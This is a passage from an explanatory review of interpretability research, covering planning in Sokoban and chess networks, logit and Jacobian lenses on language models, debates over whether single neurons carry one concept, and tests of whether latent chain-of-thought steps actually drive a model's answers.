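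Taufeeque and colleagues compared edits to their channels with edits based on probes, using 10,000 moves from their own agent. Editing the box channels redirected the agent 86.3 per cent of the time, and using a box probe did so 82.5 per cent of the time. For the channels and probe for the agent's own steps, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that probes find a representation that is "predictive, not causal", because probes also give weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan. This criticism is fair to the probe for the agent's steps but too harsh on the box probe, which did nearly as well as the channels.

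The highest score, 99.7 per cent, came from editing four channels that hold only the next move. This is close to editing the output, so we can learn little from it about the plan.

### Looking ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied the network alone, which takes in a position and proposes a move after one pass through 15 layers.

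This network learned to match the results of searches run with an earlier network, so its training answers came from a program that looks ahead, and it wasn't trained purely to win. But its training didn't specify how to reach those answers in a single pass or what its layers should represent.

The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads carry information between squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store information about a future move in the list for the square where the piece will land. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

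To test whether the network considers later moves, researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. They then ran the original position again and replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. Chess researchers usually call this kind of interchange intervention activation patching. In layer 10, patching the landing square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

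One attention head often carries information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set only this connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe built to imitate the head identified the later landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

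Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network also used information about the player's third move and, more weakly, the fourth. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disturbing a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it compares them. The mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and matters little in several other cases.

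Cruz also found that probes could recover the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect, so the network may not use this information. It could also use it in a way that patching one square at a time misses. Until someone shows that the network uses it, "it expected the pawn to take the knight" is a poor explanation of the knight move, even if a probe can read the capture.

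Cruz concedes that these experiments can't determine whether the network plans or has learned very sophisticated patterns. An explanation of a single move doesn't always depend on the answer. The later rook move can have made the knight move more attractive in either case, but claiming that the network searched for a checkmate and found one requires evidence of a search.

### A correct plan that loses

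A plan that affects the decision may still not determine it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the chess network's final move-choosing step to each layer's activations to see what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, this produced the winning move at a middle layer but a different move at the last layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, alongside 23,601 that the network solved.

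The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Probes could read the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found still made the correct first move less likely. But late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved giving up material. In 63 per cent of the puzzles, the winning move was still ahead after the last attention step, so the network dropped it in the final stage of processing.

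Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence that a preference for safety had overridden the plan. But the shift did more than remove this override, because in a general set of 10,000 puzzles the network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

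If an explanation showed only the look-ahead, readers of the forgotten puzzles would see a winning line and then a different move, with no explanation for the change. The omission would be harder to notice in a solved puzzle, where the safety preference might have supported the same move or nearly overridden it. The plan is one of several influences on the move, and a complete explanation would include how much each contributed.

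The Sokoban plan accounts for more of the agent's behaviour, though not all of it. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values that groups of channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold routes, including 29 that combine several directions, reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the number by 10.5 per cent, whereas doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

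The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another halfway through a plan, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its route. The explanation "It pushed the box right because its plan led that way" is well supported for many moves, but nobody can yet fully explain why the agent chose that plan.

### What a display of the plan would report

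A projective simulation agent can save the steps it takes, but a neural network's plan has to be read with a probe, which can make mistakes. When Bush and colleagues used a probe to read box pushes from layer 2, about 8 per cent of the probe's arrows didn't match what the agent went on to do. Some of these mismatches were probably flaws in the plan that the agent later corrected, and others were probably misreadings by the probe, but both look the same in the display.

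The map also doesn't show the order of events. Its arrows give the planned direction at each square, but where routes cross, the arrows may not show which route the agent will follow first. Explaining how the agent arrived at the plan requires a map for each tick, including the routes it dropped. The three layers can also show different plans at the same tick, so a display of only the last layer leaves out part of the process.

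That series may have to begin several moves before the decision. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained new Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per move but still carry their activations forward. They used Bush and colleagues' type of probe to compare a two-layer agent with a four-layer one. At the start of a game, the four-layer agent had the more complete plan. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well, apparently because it continued planning as it walked. Someone who examined its layers only during a later move would see a nearly finished plan but not the steps that produced it.

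## Language models: reading steps between the layers

Researchers had to search the Sokoban agent's layers for its plan, because the agent outputs moves and nothing in it links numbers to words. A language model, by contrast, finishes every computation by turning a list of numbers into words. Researchers can apply that last step to the middle layers too, and the resulting words sometimes form a chain of thought that the model never writes down. For example, when a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its middle layers yield the word "spider" before it answers "8".

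### The residual stream and the logit lens

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, which researchers call the residual stream. This list is the running total to which every layer adds:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list that layer ℓ receives, not an h-value. a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and m(ℓ) comes from the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's list at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

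Since all the layers add to the same list, we can take the list from a middle layer and treat it as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm rescales the list, as the model itself does before its last step. Sandmann and colleagues did the same with the chess network when they looked for the move it would have played at each layer. The method works only if a middle layer represents "spider" in the same way as the final layer does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that this assumption is reasonable in the last several layers and gets worse the earlier one looks.

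### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, most of whose experiments use the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct for the difference between layers with a table of weights for each layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The fraction stands for a table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final layer changes when someone slightly raises one number in layer ℓ. The small change happens at token t, and its effect can appear at t or at any later token t′. The average runs over all these positions in 1,000 prompts. The lens is then

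Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Suppose each list has only two numbers. In the final layer, the first number supports the word "spider" and the second supports "web", but the middle layer stores them in the opposite order, so a middle-layer activation of (0, 3) stands for "spider". Without the rescaling, the logit lens would give "web" a probability of 95 per cent. The later layers swap the two numbers on average, so J turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider" 95 per cent.

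Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates two effects that a single prompt mixes. In a prompt about legs, slightly strengthening "spider" in the activation makes the model more likely to say "spider" and also more likely to say "8". Over a thousand unrelated prompts, the effect on "8" mostly disappears, while the effect on "spider" remains. A word near the top of the readout is therefore one that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many texts, though the model may never say it in the current one.

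An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer rather than the steps leading to it, which makes it a poor tool for finding those steps.

### Turning the spider into an ant

The best-known example uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but the Jacobian lens finds it in the middle layers. Neuronpedia, a website with ready-made lenses for 36 models, shows a similar result for the open model Qwen, with "spiders" at the top of the readout.

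A readout alone is only a correlation, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened. Every word has a lens vector, the direction in the activations that the lens associates with it. The experimenters exchanged the amounts of two words and left everything else alone:

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the vectors for "spider" and "ant", c gives the amount of each in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. For example, an activation with 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would change to 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After this swap, the model answered "6".

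On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A successful swap is good evidence that the vector represents the concept and that it affects the answer. If the vector had stood for "small creature", replacing it should not have led to the right number of legs for an ant.

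The vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, as expected if the model uses the animal to work out the number.

They also built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split each probe into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but it produced most of the effect when the experimenters swapped concepts in 90 questions.

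| What they swapped | Model gave the matching answer |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens vectors | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, while holding the lens part at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder acts mainly by bringing the concept back into the readable part in a later layer.

Other swaps changed plans and choices. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the experimenters swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

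In another test, the model read a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. It was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and was asked to consider whether to repeat or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping them reversed the model's choice in both directions. This closely resembles the computer-repair agent, because a named strategy comes between the situation and the action.

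The steps can also appear in the right order. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's real depth, and on that scale 42 reaches the top of the list about eight layers after 21. In patching experiments, the numbers affected the result at the same depths. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, for longer calculations it has to write intermediate results into its text or, in some newer designs, feed vectors back into itself.

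We should be careful when inferring what a vector means from the effect of changing it by hand. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushes a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Adding together two vectors that each work for one task can also produce an unrelated third task. These findings don't overturn the spider result, where the effect matches the word's meaning, but they are a reason to test labels at the strengths that occur in normal use and to give less weight to an edit that works only at an unusual strength.

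### Steps that appear without being used

The same word can affect one decision and not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's intermediate layers while it read the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

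"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks. The explanation "it recognised Spanish, so it continued in Spanish" would therefore name an active concept but give the wrong cause. The passage was still in Spanish, so the model had other information to continue from.

The model can also use a count that the lens doesn't show at all. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in many places. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

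Gurnee and colleagues tested how much depends on the readable part by removing the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to say next, so that the edit would affect its reasoning more than its output. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to nearly zero. The model did almost as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse.

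They take this as evidence that the readable part serves flexible reasoning while more routine processing happens outside it. Their results fit this view, but the distinction is partly circular, because they suggest defining a routine task as one that doesn't need the readable part. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will need it. Someone explaining an agent's decision would therefore have to run the intervention for that kind of decision, and couldn't assume that the readable part was needed just because the decision seemed complicated.

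Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the hidden ones. Newer models depend less on written steps. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

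### Where the lens fails

In the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. Useful words appear from about layer 38 to 92 on the 100-point scale, and after that the lens mostly shows the next word the model will write. The early noise might mean the model has no concepts ready to put into words yet, or that it has them but the lens can't read them.

One experiment suggests that layer 38 marks a real change in the model. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries, such as France and China, in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. They measured this without the lens, but a sharp change at that depth doesn't rule out earlier steps that the lens misses.

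The lens has a vector only for concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", the name for hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input, shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Other concepts may have no clear match in the vocabulary. The experimenters tried replacing one argument with another in sixteen kinds of question, such as "the capital of France is". Of 192 swaps, 76 worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures happened when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, and missing vectors may explain many of them. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Nobody knows whether the model handles small numbers outside the readable part or represents them in directions that the lens doesn't have.

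The readout also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could reflect the thought that a spider has eight legs or the question of whether it does. The repair agent's active clips have the same problem. Methods that turn an activation into whole sentences can express these relations, but they may also add relations that aren't in the activation.

About 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position, and they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. That share doesn't measure how much of a decision the lens explains. In the probe experiment, a small share of the variance produced most of the effect, while in the line-breaking task, everything that mattered was outside the part the lens can read.

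### Tests by outsiders

An outside reviewer, asked by Anthropic for a public assessment, found the swaps of hidden steps convincing, especially in the couplet, the choice between A and B, and the arithmetic. With two colleagues, the reviewer also reproduced many of the main effects on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the averages. In some prompts, swapping the intermediate concept was about as effective as swapping the answer, so the control that separates the two may not work as clearly in every model. The reviewer considers the lens more useful for suggesting what a model may be representing than for confirming it. This seems right, since confirming a suggestion requires a swap.

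An experimenter compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, by how highly each ranked the token that the model would produce next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. More data and different settings didn't reverse the result.

This result is partly expected, because the Jacobian lens is supposed to find concepts that the model isn't about to say. In Sonnet 4.5, too, it rarely predicts the next token until the last few layers. A lens that put "spider" at the top would score badly on this test, because the next token is "8". The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its average includes effects on later tokens. The test didn't include questions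 with a known hidden step, so it gives little information about the spider result. It is still a good reason to check the lens on each model, using questions with known intermediate steps, before using it on anything else.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin and the direct route

Even when a model uses an intermediate step, it may also have another way to reach the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found two parallel routes, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and the other directly from Dallas to Austin. The model may have learned the direct route because texts often mention the two cities together.

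The explanation "It worked out that Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" therefore correctly describes one route but omits the other. How misleading this is depends on how much each route contributes, and the usual experiments can give quite different impressions of those contributions.

Suppose that the route through Texas adds 4 points to the score for Austin and the direct route adds 3. Sacramento, the capital of California, starts with no points. Softmax over these two cities gives the following:

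| Intervention | Score for Austin | Score for Sacramento | Probability of Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Remove "Texas" | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Swap "Texas" for "California" | 3 | 4 | 27% |

"Texas" supplied four of the seven points, but someone who ran only one of the tests could misjudge its role. They might conclude that the model doesn't use "Texas" if they only removed it and saw almost no change, or that everything depends on it if they only swapped it and saw the answer change. If the direct route added 5 points instead of 3, the swap wouldn't change the answer either, since Austin would still lead by 5 to 4, even though "Texas" was supplying nearly half of the support.

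The success rates for swaps should be interpreted with the same care. A successful swap shows only that the new concept outweighed any support the old answer still had from elsewhere, not that such support was absent. A failed swap may mean that the direct route was stronger, that the lens vector was a poor match, or that the model never used the step.

Removing the ten most active vectors reduced accuracy to near zero, which suggests that the model could rarely answer Gurnee and colleagues' questions through direct routes alone. But removing so many vectors over a wide band of layers may also damage the direct routes. For the Dallas question, it could remove "capital" along with "Texas".

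Parallel routes also make the idea of a sequence less exact. Texas comes before Austin on the two-step route, but the direct route may already be supporting Austin while the other is still reaching Texas. A better explanation would be "Dallas pointed to Austin directly, and also through Texas", with a score for the strength of each route. This is slow work, because a person needs a few hours to understand the traced connections even for prompts of only tens of words, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's short account of this research.

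### Agents that use more layers as they go on

The spider and Dallas questions each take a single answer. An agent that searches the web or repairs code works through many turns, and its layers may not keep the same roles from one turn to the next. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, studied this with recorded tasks in research, programming and work on tables. They skipped one layer at a time, so that the list of numbers passed through unchanged, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

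E(s, l) = largest value over token positions of ‖C(l) − C̃(l)‖ / ‖C(l)‖

C(l) is what layer l normally adds to the residual stream, and C̃(l) is what it adds when layer s is missing. A value near 0 means layer l hardly depends on layer s.

In the first turn of a programming task, a version of Qwen3 had few strong dependencies between layers, and these were mostly between nearby ones. By the fourth turn, there were more strong dependencies, and they linked layers much further apart. Skipping layers between about 10 and 45 had little effect on later predictions in the first turn but a large effect in the fourth. Cui and Luo found the same shift in two separate sets of tasks, and when the model Minimax processed task records it had produced.

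They attribute the change to growing complexity, but later turns also contain more text. E is the largest value over all token positions, so it tends to rise with the number of positions, even if the value at a typical position stays the same. Comparing hard and easy inputs of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

In a second measurement, more relevant to reading the steps, Cui and Luo compared the direction of each layer's addition with that of the list it was added to. A layer strengthens what is already there if the two point the same way, and weakens or redirects it if they point in opposite directions. In later turns, the middle and deep layers switched between these roles more often.

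A later layer may weaken a concept that the lens finds halfway through the network, as happened to winning moves in the chess network. Explaining an agent's decisions would require readouts from several layers in each turn, and intervening on a concept in one turn wouldn't establish how the agent used it in another.

### Does one neuron mean one concept?

A neuron, one of the elements inside an MLP, is the closest thing in a transformer to a projective simulation agent's clip. If each neuron had one meaning, as each clip does, people could label the neurons once and read a decision from the list of active ones.

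Researchers made the intermediate layers of language models easier to read by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a larger set of features, each closer to a single concept. For years, most researchers had thought that reading these layers was hopeless, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

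*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

In this view, many apparent mixtures come from a meaning that has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron simply responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

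This would make the label "V shape" right and "cat or car" wrong. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and whether one counts weak activations.

Suppose an explanation runs through ten neurons, and each has a 90 per cent chance of representing one main concept, independently of the others. All ten will do so only 35 per cent of the time. If two related concepts are also acceptable, each neuron's chance rises to 97 per cent, and the chance for all ten rises to 74 per cent. A modest disagreement about what counts as one concept therefore greatly changes how many explanations a reader can accept as written.

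Some of the experts MIT Technology Review consulted were not persuaded. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since knowing what a part responds to is much less than knowing how all the parts together produce a decision.

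Later work further supports the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

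That result is narrower than the claim that each neuron represents one concept. A neuron could add different concepts in different texts without ever adding two at once, so its label might still depend on the context. Shone and Dunlap also use the Jacobian lens to interpret what neurons add, so they may miss anything the lens can't identify.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. Linsefors expects a transformer to pack concepts together in the residual stream, where it needs the space, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because packing everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, individual neurons could be readable even though the residual stream they write to is not.

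Single neurons seem to be practical units for tracing a decision. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing what a model is doing takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. It also introduced a tool that traces connections between neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to write a description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. With these descriptions, another model could tell texts that activate a neuron from random ones with 95 per cent accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

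The number of active neurons is a bigger obstacle to reading the layers than working out what each neuron means. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, which raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 per cent but still left 320 active neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 layers, a reader would have to follow 12,800 labelled neurons for a single token, compared with a handful of clips for a whole repair.

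The problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

A display would have to group these neurons or leave most of them out. The 2.9 per cent limit is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show which neurons can be left out. A weak neuron that has little effect on average may still change a close decision, and nobody would notice that the explanation omits it without removing the neuron from the model and running that decision again.

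## Language models trained to reason in hidden vectors

Researchers have trained some language models to reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written steps. Between the question and the answer, the model produces a short series of vectors, called a latent chain of thought. Each vector becomes part of the input for the next. A program can save the whole series, but the vectors have no labels.

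### Feeding the last vector back in

A model that writes out its reasoning reduces its final-layer vector to one word, looks up the vector for that word, and takes this as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the detour through words. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the final-layer vector straight back:

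h(t) = F(x, z(1), …, z(t))

z(t+1) = g(h(t))

Here x is the question, F is the whole network, h(t) is its final-layer vector at the latest position, and the z's are the latent steps. In Coconut, g is the identity function, so z(t+1) = h(t). After K steps, often six, a marker switches the model back to words, and it gives answer y with probability p(y | x, z(1), …, z(K)).

Coconut learns in stages. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution for her total time has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The model first trains on all three steps. Then one or two vectors replace the first step, and more replace each later step until no written steps remain. The training loss counts only the text after the vectors, so the first vector has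 to help the model write "5 × 8 = 40", but nothing requires it to store "30". Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't push a vector to compress the step it replaces.

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model learn latent steps from its own written reasoning. The same model practises two tasks. As the teacher it writes out the solution, and as the student it produces six vectors and then the answer. The training loss is

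L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(match)

The first two terms measure errors in the text. The third measures how far the student's activations are from the teacher's, only at the token just before the answer. The student has to nearly match the teacher's activations at that token, but it can use the six vectors in any way that achieves this. In CODI, g is a small two-layer network. A CODI version of GPT-2 solved 43.7 per cent of GSM8K, against 44.1 per cent for GPT-2 trained to write its steps and 19.1 per cent for GPT-2 trained to answer directly.

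The series looks like a deliberation path in projective simulation, with the question as the percept, the vectors as clips and the answer as the action. But the repair agent discards the symptoms once it has a hypothesis, so they can't affect the remedy directly. A latent reasoner still has access to the whole question x when it answers, so it could produce six vectors and then not use them.

### Intermediate values in modular arithmetic

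Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for reasoning steps in a task whose intermediate values are known exactly. They trained a three-layer CODI model to compute

s(1) = x(1), s(t) = s(t−1) · x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the intermediate value is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The answer is 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves 23.

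The logit lens detected the intermediate value at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 36 and 71 per cent. Liang and Pan then ran two kinds of intervention. In one, they replaced the activations at one position with those from a problem with the same last input but a different intermediate value. In the other, they let the answer draw on only one of the positions between the question and the answer.

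| Position | Model switches to the other problem's answer | Accuracy when only this position is available |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

When the model has no other source for the intermediate value, it can sometimes get it from the later steps to produce its answer, although the first column alone would suggest that those steps hold nothing useful. The model probably keeps several copies of the value and normally relies on the early ones. A swap at the start marker works because the model builds the later copies from it.

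The last input affects the answer by a different route. When Liang and Pan corrupted it, restoring the latent vectors never recovered the right answer, but restoring the position just before the answer did. So the explanation "it worked out 37 and multiplied by 6" fits the evidence, but the latent steps contain only the 37.

With three updates, both intermediate values usually appeared, in the right order, but with four or more, even with 31, only the last one or two did. Varying the number of latent steps from 1 to 20 didn't produce a longer sequence. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy fell sharply and the intermediate values disappeared from the readout.

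They trace the difference to information that the task itself destroys. If the current value is s and the next two inputs are 10 and 5, the value becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which is 6 modulo 50 whatever s was. The loss is usually partial. Multiplying by 25, for example, preserves only whether s was odd or even. About 59 per cent of random inputs destroy some information when the modulus is 50, and none do when it is prime.

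A missing early value is therefore not always a gap in the explanation. If the inputs 10 and 5 have erased all information about earlier values, a path that starts at 6 omits nothing that the right answer depends on. If only some of that information is lost, the right answer still depends on the earlier values, and the readout doesn't show how the model used them.

### Which steps change the answer

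Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI versions of three models, from GPT-2 to the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They set one of the six latent vectors to zero, let the model continue, and counted how often its final answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed at least 10 to 20 per cent of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10 per cent. The steps that mattered more were often in the middle. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and weaker models were more sensitive than stronger ones.

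Li and colleagues also measured how each step affects the later ones:

W(t, s) = average of KL(p(s) ‖ p(s, after zeroing step t))

Here p(s) is the model's distribution over answers when the experimenters make it answer at step s, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Written reasoning steps mainly affected the next step, whereas latent steps often affected distant ones. In Coconut, the strongest link often ran from an early step directly to the last. A display of steps 1 to 6 would show the order in which the model computed the vectors, but readers would be wrong to assume that each step followed from the one before.

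In a further test, the experimenters cut the series short and asked for the answer. Of the CommonsenseQA questions the model could solve, it solved nearly all within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the number solved often kept rising until the sixth. This number can't fall, because a problem counts as solved once the right answer has appeared, even if the model later changes its answer.

### A changed problem and an unchanged answer

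The strongest claims for latent reasoning came from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed. A simplified puzzle might read "Tom is a blick. Every blick is a dorn. Every dorn is a fep. Is Tom a fep or a gorp?", with many other statements mixed in. Coconut did better on these puzzles than a model that wrote out its steps. Hao and colleagues found several possible next categories at once in the latent steps, and concluded that the model was searching branches in parallel.

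If the model follows the links, changing a link should change its answer. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* by editing one statement in each of 405 puzzles so that the other answer became correct. In the example, "every dorn is a fep" would become "every dorn is a gorp". They repeated the test throughout the training of a GPT-2 Coconut model.

| Training epoch | Latent steps | Right before the edit | Switched to the new right answer | Kept the old answer |
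|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 322 | 220 | 41 |
| 16 | 3 | 339 | 128 | 157 |
| 20 | 3 | 367 | 104 | 240 |
| 48 | 6 | 391 | 65 | 326 |

The last two columns count only puzzles that the model had solved before the edit. As the model became more accurate, it followed the edits less often. By epoch 48, it followed the edit in 17 per cent of the puzzles it had solved, compared with 73 per cent for a model that wrote out its steps. CODI hardly responded to edits at any point in training, and followed them in 4 per cent of solved puzzles at its selected checkpoint.

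The response to edits fell most sharply at epoch 16, when vectors replaced the third written step. The fall was largest on puzzles that needed only three steps, which now had no written steps left. Jin and colleagues then delayed the replacement by six epochs, and the fall came six epochs later. This is good evidence that removing the written steps caused the fall.

The edits might have confused the model, so the researchers also tried edits that left the right answer unchanged. On 345 matched puzzles, the final model was right 97 per cent of the time after these edits and 21 per cent after edits that changed the answer. A model that ignored the edited statement would get similar scores. The final model also gave exactly the same answers when random noise replaced all its latent vectors. It evidently solves most puzzles from something else in the question, though the experiment doesn't identify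 what.

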